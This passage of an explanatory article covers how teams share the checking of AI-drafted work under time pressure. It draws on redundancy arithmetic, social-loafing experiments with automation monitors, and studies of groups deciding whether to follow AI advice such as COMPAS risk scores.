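# How groups divide the checking of AI output under time pressure

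## Ways to share out checking, and what a deadline changes

AI tools now draft reports, write code and mark up medical images faster than the people responsible for that work can check it. When several people share the responsibility, they have to divide the checking, often to a deadline. AI safety researchers face a larger form of the same problem in scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise AI work that people could not reliably check without help.

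Suppose three analysts have forty one-page company summaries, which an AI tool drafted from annual reports, and one hour before the client expects them. Earlier batches suggest that about ten of the summaries contain a wrong figure, but nobody knows which. Checking one summary thoroughly against the annual report takes six minutes, so checking all forty would take four hours of work. One analyst has to assemble and send the final document, which leaves the other two with two hours of checking time between them, half of what they need.

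### What a check costs

Verifying an AI output means checking it against evidence other than the output itself. For example, an analyst can verify a summary of an annual report by comparing its figures with those in the report. An analyst who passes the summary on because it seems sensible has not verified it. Sensible prose is weak evidence of accuracy, because a language model writes wrong figures as fluently as right ones. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes the same distinction for scientific papers: AI can make them plausible, but readers still have to establish whether they are reliable.

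Verification labor covers both the time and attention a group spends on checking and how the group divides them. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, an economic model of peer review, separates the depth of a review from its load, meaning the reviewer time it takes. With an hour to check forty summaries, one analyst can spend six minutes on each of ten or a minute and a half on each of the forty. The load is an hour either way, but checking only ten allows much deeper reviews.

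Checking can take nearly as much effort as doing the work. Feng and Liu (2026) explain why in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, an essay on handing research tasks to AI agents. Someone reviewing another person's script first has to work out what it should do, then compare each step with that, then decide whether each difference is harmless or a mistake. The person who wrote the script gained that understanding while writing it. Likewise, checking whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method.

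This argument fits some work much better than other work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines an analyst who needs an hour and a half to write a page of figures about three companies without AI. With an AI draft, an analyst who compares it with the companies' filings and corrects two wrong figures finishes in thirty-four minutes, while one who just reads the draft and likes it finishes in six. Looking up a figure takes much less time than writing the page, so the AI saves time here even when the analyst checks the draft properly. The length of an answer is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief answer can rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, and that a claim an expert assesses in minutes can take a novice days. The choice of checker therefore affects how long checking takes,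 however many checkers a group uses.

### The basic arrangements

In redundant checking, two or more people examine the same item, either in parallel, each with a copy, or in sequence. Nurses and pharmacists routinely double-check drugs, and hospital guidance on this emphasizes independence. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* asks two people to check separately, neither knowing what the other found. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* calls looking over your own work a self-check, which all staff are expected to do anyway and which does not count as a second check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* calls a second check "primed" when the first person's information or behavior has influenced it. Sequential checking makes priming more likely, because the second person sees the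 first one's marks. Parallel checking avoids it if the two don't share their findings until both have finished, but then someone must compare two sets of notes.

In split checking, each checker takes different items or different aspects of the same items. The two analysts could take twenty summaries each, or one could check the revenue figures in all forty while the other checks names and dates.

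Under triage, a group uses a rule, often based on an AI score, to decide which items get more, less or no human checking. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) describes the general form as a low-effort, unreliable screen of the whole pool, followed by accurate but scarce verification of a few candidates. The analysts might check only the summaries for which the tool reports low confidence. Any errors in the high-confidence summaries would then reach the client unchecked, so the arrangement depends on how well the score identifies summaries that contain errors.

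A group can also appoint a critic, a member whose job is to look for reasons the output is wrong while the others keep using it. This works better for a single shared decision than for a stack of forty documents. The critic has permission to slow the group down, which matters when everyone else wants to finish.

The last option is to leave the check to whoever receives the work. The analysts send out all forty summaries unchecked. By Lijo's accounting, this moves the time to somebody else rather than saving it. The total may even grow, because every later reader who needs to rely on a summary has to repeat the check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* makes this point about scientific papers. It is also possible that no later reader checks at all. Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, says it has more than one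 person extract the data from every report because peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect mistakes made at that stage.

### How checkers go wrong

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) contrasts both with the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A group can eliminate overreliance by rejecting everything, so either measure is of little use without the other. Both terms also depend on whether the output is right. An analyst who accepts a correct summary without checking it has not overrelied on the tool in this sense, although the same habit will produce overreliance the next time a summary is wrong.

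Social loafing, which arises only in groups, means putting in less effort on a shared task than one would alone, typically because each person feels their contribution will hardly matter. Experimenters have measured this loss of effort in pairs monitoring the same automated system. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one saw or gave. A checker may anchor on the AI's figure, a colleague's verdict or their own early guess. For example, an analyst who reads the AI's summary before opening the annual report may anchor on the summary.

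Arbitration is the agreed procedure for settling a disagreement between checkers, or between a checker and the AI. Cochrane tells its reviewers to write the procedure down before they start. The two reviewers first discuss the disagreement, because most disagreements come from a slip by one of them. If discussion fails, another person decides. If that doesn't resolve it, the reviewers ask the original study's authors, and if that fails too, they report the disagreement. A team with an hour left may not have time for these steps, so it also needs a default, such as leaving a disputed summary out of the package.

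### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an analyst who spends a minute and a half on each summary catches 70% of the errors. One analyst can then check all forty summaries in the hour and find seven of the ten wrong ones.

If the other analyst independently checks the same forty, an error gets through only when both miss it, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The pair therefore catches 91% of errors, and about one wrong summary reaches the client instead of three.

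That gain can disappear if each analyst eases off because the other is also looking. If each one's rate falls to 45%, the pair catches 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, which is what one analyst would have caught alone. The team has used a second hour of labor without catching more, yet believes it has done a double check.

Two analysts' checks may not be independent even when both work at full effort in separate rooms. Suppose a fifth of the errors would fool anybody, perhaps because the company corrected its figures in a later filing that no one thinks to open. An analyst who catches 70% of all errors must then catch 87.5% of the remaining four-fifths. Two such analysts together catch 0.8 × (1 − 0.125²), or about 79%, and adding more analysts cannot raise the total above 80%.

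Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved the general result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, for programs that different people write to the same specification. Such programs fail independently only if every input is equally likely to make them fail. When some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, and the excess equals the variance of the failure rate across inputs. The same algebra applies to checkers. In the example, the chance of a miss is 100% for a fifth of the errors and 12.5% for the rest. The variance is 0.1225, or 12.25 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between 91% and the unrounded 78.75%.

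The 91% also assumes that the team corrects a summary if either analyst objects. If both must object, the pair catches only 0.7² = 49% of the errors, compared with 70% for one analyst alone. But requiring both objections reduces false alarms. Suppose each analyst also wrongly objects to a tenth of the thirty correct summaries. One analyst then raises three false alarms, while two raise nearly six if either can object and fewer than one if both must agree. A group that fears overreliance should act on a single objection, and one that suffers more from underreliance may want to require two.

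Under split checking, each analyst spends three minutes on each of twenty summaries, which takes the same two hours in total. Whether this catches more errors than redundant checking depends on how much the extra minute and a half per summary helps. Lijo uses a formula from the theory of search, in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. On this assumption, an analyst who catches 70% of errors in one unit of time catches 91% in two, because doubling the time squares the chance of a miss. Split checking then matches redundant checking at its best. Analysts also don't have to ignore a colleague's presence, and one person is responsible for each summary.

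The assumed gain may be too large. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same curve but makes each further step of effort harder than the last, since early checks pick up the obvious errors and later ones require recomputation or an outside expert. If doubling the time raised an analyst's catch rate only from 70% to 80%, two analysts who both checked everything would catch more errors than two who split the work, as long as sharing responsibility left each with a catch rate above about 55%.

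| Arrangement | Assumption | Errors caught | Wrong summaries missed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, one hour | Full effort | 70% | 3 |
| Redundant, two hours | Independent, full effort | 91% | about 1 |
| Redundant, two hours | Each eases off to 45% | 70% | 3 |
| Redundant, two hours | A fifth of errors fool anybody | 79% | about 2 |
| Redundant, two hours | Each eases off to 45%, and a fifth of errors fool anybody | 65% | 3 to 4 |
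| Split, two hours | Double time lifts 70% to 91% | 91% | about 1 |
| Split, two hours | Double time lifts 70% to 80% | 80% | 2 |

Errors that fool everybody get past both arrangements equally. When they make up a fifth of all errors, split checking also catches no more than 79%. Redundant checking is mainly better at catching errors that fool one person but not another. That is a reason to pair checkers who differ, and Cochrane accordingly prefers to pair a topic specialist with a methods specialist.

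### What the clock does

Under a deadline, each minute of checking is harder to spare, but a mistake that gets out does as much harm as before. Lijo's model allows a rough estimate of the effect. It assumes that the worker wants to keep total minutes low, including those somebody later spends on escaped errors. Checking then saves time only if the AI's error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*), where κ is the time to find an error, *R* is the time to repair it and *c* is the time it takes up later if it escapes. If an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and ten hours to undo after it escapes, the threshold is about 0.85%. As long as the AI's error rate is above that, a worker who checks for the ideal length of time lets through wrong drafts at exactly the threshold rate.

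The model contains no deadline, but we can add one by assuming that time pressure doubles the value of each of the worker's own minutes. The threshold then becomes 2κ/(*c* − 2*R*), about 1.7%, and roughly twice as many errors go undetected, even though nobody in the calculation is careless or overtrusting. Some of what looks like negligence after a rushed job will therefore be a sensible response to the deadline. A group that wants fewer errors may do better to make checks quicker, for example by having the tool give a page number for every figure, than to urge people to try harder.

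The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel says that people in a hurry make an efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. When the demand for output is high, they become less thorough until they meet the output target. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of Hollnagel's book, lists the usual tactics. With omission, the analysts would leave some summaries unread. With reduced precision, they would skim all forty. With filtering, they would check only revenue. Queuing means putting a task off in the hope of a lull, so once the hour was up, the analysts would be leaving the check to the client.

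The rules of thumb in *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) include two shortcuts for groups, "Will be checked by someone else" and "Has been checked by someone else". Either can be reasonable. In Lijo's model, the ideal checking time falls as the expected number of remaining errors falls, so an analyst who knows that a careful colleague has already checked the stack should spend less time on it. But in a sequential check, the first analyst may rely on the second to check a summary while the second assumes the first already has, so the summary can get both signatures without being checked.

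Hollnagel considers such trade-offs normal and even necessary. A team with half the time it needs can hardly avoid them, but it can make them knowingly. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term verification debt for checking that is still outstanding when people carry an AI contribution into a later claim or decision. An unchecked summary creates debt when it goes into the client's package, but not while it sits in a folder as a draft. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a gate before each consequential step, where a named person either makes sure the check is done or openly accepts the debt. The analysts could accept it by adding a line to the covering note that lists the companies whose figures nobody has compared with the annual report. This takes a minute, and the client then knows which figures to check.

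Any group that checks AI output under a deadline has to decide who checks what, how to resolve disagreements between members or between a member and the AI, and when to skip the check and who makes that decision. The group should preferably settle these questions before the work starts.

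## Two people watching the same automated system

In the worked example above, a second checker added nothing if each analyst made less effort because the other was also checking. Psychologists have tested for this effect for more than two decades by having people supervise automated systems alone and in pairs. High-hazard industries already rely on two-person checks, although Watson and Sides point out in *Check Mate* that little evidence supports this reliance.

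### Crews that missed as much as individuals

The early experiments concerned aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simplified flight task in which students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Six times, the aid failed to announce an event, and a student who then did nothing made an omission error. Another six times, it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who followed it made a commission error.

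In an experiment with 80 students working alone, an automated aid made them less watchful. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves, missed 0.18. The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

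A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The copilot helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. Crews made as many omission errors and as many commission errors as individuals did. The overall averages were 1.85 and 3.25 respectively, each out of six. If crew members had watched as closely as people working alone, and had missed events independently, a crew would have made only about 0.6 omission errors. An experiment of this size would probably have detected an improvement that large, but it could have missed a small one.

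Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made a significant difference. Explaining beforehand how people over-rely on such aids reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the normal training, but had no significant effect on omissions. A companion study at NASA tested trained pilots in two-person crews but had no matching group of solo pilots, so this comparison of one person with two is based on students.

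The experimenters recorded only the crew's responses, so the results don't show why the second person failed to help. A copilot may have stopped watching the gauges, watched them without noticing the problem, or noticed it and not spoken up, and each of these failures would need a different remedy.

### Counting the checks

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) of the Technical University of Berlin asked 36 people to run a simulated control room in a chemical plant. Participants had to order chemicals, exchange coolant and monitor an automated process at the same time. The automated system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two readings, and the computer logged every click, so the researchers could see what each person checked. Participants had five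 seconds to begin each check and gained three more for every reading they opened.

Some participants worked alone. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same process and that only the pair's joint result would count. Over 48 minutes, the system made 144 diagnoses. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of them, while people in pairs checked 85 each, about 25% fewer. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. With only 36 participants, a modest advantage for pairs remains possible, but most of the apparent advantage came in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as they gained practice, while people in pairs checked slightly less.

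On average, the two members of a pair made about 169 checks between them but covered only 125 diagnoses, because they both checked about 44 of the same ones. If they had split the diagnoses, they could have covered all of them with 144 checks.

Counting checks separates reduced effort from poor skill. The automated system in this experiment never made a mistake, so nobody could fail to recognize one, and the lower number of checks in pairs reflects effort alone. When a system does make mistakes, a miss comes from too little effort if the log shows that the person never opened the readings, and from poor skill or attention if they opened them and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The same method works for AI reviewers. Lijo logged one model's lookups and found that in all 20 reviews where it opened a line exposing a wrong figure, it went on to correct the figure. In *Measuring AI Agents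 as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), AI agents reported a deletion in all 186 runs in which they opened the altered log and in none of the 138 in which they did not.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek ran two more experiments, this time with automation failures to find. Participants who shared the monitoring again made fewer checks, and they found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Participants in another group of pairs expected individual feedback on their performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone, and each pair together found more failures than a single operator. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had seen a similar effect among 46 participants in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, although the expected feedback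 in that study reduced the loafing without clearly eliminating it.

The feedback was due only after the session, so it could not have taught anyone to check better. It must have worked by motivating people. This suggests that a group can keep double checks effective with fairly little effort by recording who checked which items and telling people beforehand that it will review the record.

### Checking after a robot

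The operators in these pairs worked in parallel, but people more often check AI output in sequence, starting from something the tool has already produced. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this arrangement with 42 students, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board the student uncovered and for how long.

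One group worked alone. The other received boards with red marks around defects. The researchers had scripted these marks, but they seemed to come from an industrial robot arm that mimed an inspection first. The marks were correct for the first 240 images but left out five of the 24 defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

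Recorded effort was similar in both groups. Students uncovered roughly 90% of each board and sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image to 11. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working with the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they uncovered. Other researchers have similarly observed pilots scanning a display without noticing that the autopilot is in the wrong mode. Counting checks can therefore identify people who never opened a reading, but not those who opened it without taking it in.

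The evidence for this is fairly weak. The groups differed by about one defect per person, and the result was significant only because the researchers tested for a difference in the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test would have put it just above the usual 5% threshold. The low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss things they rarely find, could also explain the result. Students working alone had 96 unmarked defects to find, while those working after the robot had five, all near the end, so the second group might have missed more whether or not they thought of the robot as a teammate. The practical problem is the same either way, because a good AI tool leaves few errors for the next person to find.

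### Hiding the first result

A second check is blinded when the second checker cannot see the first checker's result. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with human inspectors and no AI tool. Participants searched noisy images made to resemble mammograms for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. They had no time limit, but the frame around each set of four images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. The 320 images contained 36 targets, nine in each quarter of the session.

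The first experiment compared 20 people working alone with 19 who believed they were first inspectors and 21 who believed they were second inspectors. It was blinded, so nobody saw a partner's marks. Cymek found no sign of loafing. All three groups spent similar time and searched similar areas, and the first and second inspectors found slightly, but not significantly, more targets than people working alone. Cymek then combined the results of first and second inspectors to estimate team performance. Teams found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for solo inspectors and about 64% for what two independent solo inspectors would together have found. A team also made more false alarms over the whole session (3.0) than a solo inspector (1.6).

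In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector but were again scripted. The marks showed every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

| Unblinded experiment | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | False alarms in the whole session |
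|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Team combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors were significantly faster than first inspectors but not significantly faster than people working alone, so their speed is not clear evidence of social loafing. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors came from first inspectors taking longer than solo ones. First inspectors may have been more careful because they knew somebody would see their marks, but the difference between them and solo inspectors was just short of statistical significance.

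Blinding changed how the two inspectors divided their effort but made little difference to how many targets they found together. In the last quarter of the session, teams found 70% of targets in the blinded experiment and 67% in the unblinded one. However, the second inspectors saw no marks in that quarter, so we can infer little from the comparison about how they would treat a colleague's incomplete marks. The scripted marks also never included a false alarm, so second inspectors had no chance to remove one, a benefit possible only when the check is unblinded.

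Other experiments have found much stronger effects of seeing a partner's work. Cymek describes two earlier ones, again in a simulated chemical plant, where participants inspected products while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw the results of a highly reliable partner checked far less than people working alone, while those who could not see the results did not. The pairs in both experiments still found more defects than individuals. In *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), people checked a document for errors. Those who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more, but those who followed a less reliable one did not. In a materials-testing experiment that Cymek also reviews, the first inspector found only 66% of the flaws. Being told that this colleague was highly experienced did not make second inspectors work less hard,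 apparently because they judged their partner by the errors they saw.

The risk seems greatest when the first checker is nearly always right, the second can see the first one's results, and the second has other work to do. These conditions are common when people check a good AI tool under a deadline. Cymek suspects that the extra workload explains why loafing was much stronger in the chemical plant than in the image search. But the second inspectors in the plant did not put more effort into their other task when they cut back on checking, so they were not simply moving time to where they needed it more.

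### Feeling responsible without checking

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human worked with an AI system than with a colleague. The reverse might be expected if people check less when they share work with a machine. In four online studies, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. In some versions, the participants imagined being that employee. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminatory lending, but did not identify which member had caused it.

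In the first study, participants who imagined working with the AI rated their own responsibility at 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who imagined working with a colleague rated it at 41. Two later studies found gaps of about ten points in the same direction. Participants also assigned more responsibility to the human when they judged somebody else's team. Nyilasy and colleagues mainly attribute the effect to people seeing an AI system as having less freedom to choose its actions. In the study that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect, while beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain it.

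People who expect to take the blame have a reason to check carefully, but these studies don't show that they do. The participants had nothing to check, and they answered after hearing that something had gone wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated responsibility rather than behavior, and they did not preregister the studies. The studies also compare two kinds of partner, whereas the loafing experiments compare sharing a task with doing it alone. Somebody could feel more responsible working with an AI than with a colleague, but still less responsible than when working alone.

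The monitoring experiments give more direct evidence that people can feel responsible and still check less thoroughly. In the 2016 chemical-plant study, people in pairs reported feeling about as liable and as motivated as people working alone, but made a quarter fewer checks. In the circuit-board study, people in both groups said they felt responsible and had put in a lot of effort, but those working after the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed.

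Social loafing usually occurs because people's own effort seems unlikely to matter, and the same reason may explain this. After 240 boards with perfect marks, an inspector can feel fully answerable for the next board and still expect a careful search of it to find nothing. The inspector has to decide whether to check before any error is visible, and would be blamed only after one was found.

Feelings of responsibility may matter more when they concern the checking itself. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable to the experimenters did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the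 gauges and the map tended to make more errors. These are correlations, and conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more. Still, they fit with the success of individual feedback, which also directs attention to a person's own checking. Mosier's pilots also often remembered seeing cues that had not been there, so a log is much more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they checked.

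### How well the results carry over

Most of these participants were students who did a simple task for an hour or two, often with a stranger or a fictitious partner. Most of the systems were conventional automation, and participants could find the one correct answer with a few clicks or a careful look. Errors in a language model's draft can take judgment to recognize, and a second reader may know things that the first does not. People loaf less on difficult tasks where they feel that their contribution is needed, so pairs checking such drafts might keep up their effort better than pairs monitoring conventional automation.

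Researchers disagree about whether loafing is worse outside the laboratory. The circuit-board researchers told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that they expect motivation to drop more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. But *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen* ("Teamwork and synergy in groups"), from the University of Münster, describes laboratory and field studies showing that people can also work harder in groups than alone, particularly when they feel that others depend on them. That research is about group work in general, so it doesn't show what happens when a reliable machine has already done most of the job.

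These experiments also do not isolate the effect of a deadline. The chemical-plant and image-search tasks both put people under some time pressure, but it was the same for everyone. Cymek leaves the effect of time pressure on second checkers to future research.

Studies with generative AI are still rare. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent, and the way the interface presented the agent affected how much loafing some participants reported. This is again a self-reported measure of effort. Papers in the wider literature on people working with AI are also hard to compare, because many omit relevant details. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of 86 such papers, found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output.

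## Small groups that must agree on whether to follow the AI

People in the monitoring experiments could check separately, and the experimenters pooled the results. A hiring committee or a clinical team has to settle on one answer, so its members must decide what to do when they disagree with each other or with the AI. Discussion could help a group judge the AI's answer better than one person would, because a member who spots a mistake can point it out to the rest. The group could also do worse than one person if it lets the AI decide when its members cannot agree.

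### Individuals and chatrooms with the same risk score

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with small groups in an experiment with 326 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for pay. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Florida, including their age, race, criminal history and current charge, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to score defendants' risk from 1 to 10. The experimenters presented a score of 5 or more as "will reoffend".

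Everyone began alone with eight practice cases and learned after each one what the defendant had really done. COMPAS was right on five of the eight, so participants had seen that it made mistakes. Participants then judged six more defendants, with 93 people working alone and 233 in 92 groups. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom and could move on only when they all chose the same answer. The experimenters tried to form groups of three, but dropouts left 43 groups with two members. Assignment was mostly random, although 22 people worked alone because no group had formed for them within five minutes.

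The experiment compared six aspects of the decisions: accuracy, reliance, confidence, understanding of the tool, fairness and accountability.

| Measure | Individuals | Groups | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55% | 58% | No |
| Followed COMPAS, all cases | 60% | 73% | Yes |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% | Yes |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% | Yes |
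| Confidence when correctly rejecting COMPAS (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.09 | Yes, narrowly |
| Understanding of what drives COMPAS (correlation) | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Accuracy gap between White and Black defendants | 14 points | 2 points | Yes |
| Credit given to COMPAS for correct decisions (1 = equal share) | 0.89 | 0.96 | Yes |

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they had less underreliance but more overreliance. They were no better at telling when to follow it. Individuals followed it 10 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and groups followed it 8 points more often.

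Groups were 13 points more accurate than individuals on cases where COMPAS was right and 15 points less accurate where it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If a tool is right with probability *p*, the net gain is 13*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points. COMPAS was right for 57% of the profiles in the experimenters' pool, which gives a gain of about one point. A group with the same habits would gain about ten points from a tool that was right 90% of the time, and would do worse than an individual with any tool that was right less than 54% of the time. Whether a group benefits from agreeing with its AI more often therefore depends on how often the AI is right, which the group may not know.

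Groups and individuals were about equally confident overall, but individuals lost confidence when they went against COMPAS and groups did not. Neither groups nor individuals understood the tool, and their ratings of how much each fact in the profile influenced its predictions had almost no relation to the real influences.

Accuracy differed less by race for groups than for individuals. Individuals predicted correctly for 48% of Black defendants and 62% of White defendants, while groups did so for 57% and 59%. However, groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other fairness measures, including how much more often they predicted reoffending for Black defendants than for White ones. Because only one of several measures differed, and only modestly, the evidence that groups decide more fairly is weak.

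As a measure of accountability, participants divided credit or blame among themselves, their teammates and COMPAS after learning the outcome. Compared with people working alone, group members gave COMPAS slightly more credit for correct decisions and themselves slightly less. They blamed COMPAS about as much for wrong decisions.

### When the AI breaks the tie

The chat logs suggest some reasons why groups followed COMPAS more. Many discussions opened with its prediction, which may have anchored the members. Some members reminded the others of the prediction or cited it to support their own view. When members could not persuade each other, they sometimes agreed to "just go with the machine".

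Some of the extra reliance may also come from a reminder in the chatroom rather than from deciding in a group. A bot always opened the chat by stating the COMPAS prediction, whereas people working alone saw the prediction only beside the profile.

A rough calculation shows how much tie-breaking could matter. It assumes that group members judge each case independently and that each agrees with COMPAS as often as people working alone did. It also assumes that groups of three go with their majority, while pairs follow COMPAS unless both members disagree with it. When COMPAS is wrong, groups of three would then follow it 54% of the time and pairs 78% of the time (1 − 0.47²). Given the mix of group sizes in the experiment, the average is 65%. The same calculation gives 77% for cases where COMPAS is right. The groups in the experiment actually followed COMPAS 68% of the time when it was wrong and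 76% of the time when it was right.

The close match does not prove that this is what happened, because two people reading the same profile do not judge it independently, and many groups argued about the case itself. But it shows that a group can become more reliant on an AI without anyone in it trusting the AI more, if its members settle disagreements by following the AI. If the pairs had instead followed COMPAS only when both members agreed with it, they would have accepted 28% of its wrong predictions but only 40% of its right ones.

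Groups rejected COMPAS's prediction when a member had a strong reason to. In one chat, a participant objected that the defendant had only one earlier offense, committed as a juvenile, and the others quickly agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups defer to the AI when all members have weak and conflicting opinions, and overrule it when one member is sure.

Mixing people who think differently can make objections more likely. The experimenters measured how much race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each participant's own predictions. The 13 groups whose members differed most in these influences followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. The more diverse groups were not detectably more accurate, and the comparison is only exploratory because there were so few of them.

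### Groups that relied on the AI less

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with logic puzzles. Twenty-two master's students worked alone with an AI, and others worked in teams of four. The study was very small. The paper reports six teams, although its statistics imply seven.

Participants had three minutes for each of 19 multiple-choice puzzles. Everyone spent the first minute answering privately. Students working alone then had two minutes to consult the AI and give a final answer. Some teams also saw the AI's answer then and discussed it for two minutes. The other teams discussed the puzzle for a minute without the AI, agreed on an answer, and then had one more minute to consult the AI and decide whether to change their answer. The AI was a mock-up with scripted answers and explanations. Thirteen of its answers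 were right and six were wrong.

Natali and colleagues counted how often people gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Teams did this significantly less often than individuals. Teams that saw the AI's answer first got 79% of their final answers right, and teams that talked first got 75%, compared with 69% for individuals and 68% for the AI. The teams' lead over the AI was not statistically significant.

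The paper concludes that discussion with peers improves performance more than AI does, but its figures for the teams that talked first show a larger improvement after they saw the AI's answers. Combining the members' private answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors. The first discussion reduced these to 32, and the minute with the AI reduced them to about 19. That last minute also allowed more discussion, so the AI may not have caused all of the second reduction.

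### Why the two experiments disagree

The tasks differ in what a group member can prove. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, so one good solver can keep a team from accepting the AI's mistake. But nobody can prove from a short profile that a defendant will reoffend. In a pilot study for the COMPAS experiment, people without the tool were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Groups judging defendants had little evidence to set against the tool's prediction, and a confident member was not necessarily right.

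The studies also differed in when people saw the AI's answer. In the puzzle study, everyone gave a private answer first. In the COMPAS experiment, people saw the prediction from the start, so they could anchor on it before forming a view, and nobody had to admit to changing their mind. The puzzle study offers some direct evidence that order matters. Teams that talked before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to abandon a correct answer because of it, but more likely to reject the AI's answer when it was right. But those teams also had half as much time with the AI, and there were only three or four teams in each arrangement.

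How accurate an AI seems can also affect how much people trust it. In the COMPAS experiment, participants saw the tool make mistakes during practice and did about as well as it did. The mock-up in the puzzle study gave nine right answers in a row and then got six of the last ten wrong. That sequence should encourage overreliance, so the AI's record alone cannot explain why the puzzle teams resisted it better. The sequence may still have affected individuals more than teams, since a team needs only one member to notice that the answers have got worse.

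Finally, the two studies measured different things. Chiang and colleagues counted every agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance, including cases where the group would have made the same mistake unaided. Natali and colleagues counted only cases where people had a correct answer and gave it up. A group could therefore score badly on the first measure and well on the second. Having members answer privately before they see the AI's recommendation may reduce anchoring, and it lets the team see afterwards how often the AI's advice changed their answers for the worse.

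### Giving the group a dissenter

If groups agree with the AI too readily, one remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favored option, whatever they really think. People often do this unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying and may worry that it will make them unpopular. A language model could take the role instead, since it has no standing in the group to lose.

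In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this with another task of predicting reoffending. Group members first made private predictions, then saw a recommendation from an AI model called RiskComp and discussed the case. When nobody had more to add, each person gave a final prediction and the majority decided, so the group did not have to keep talking until everybody agreed.

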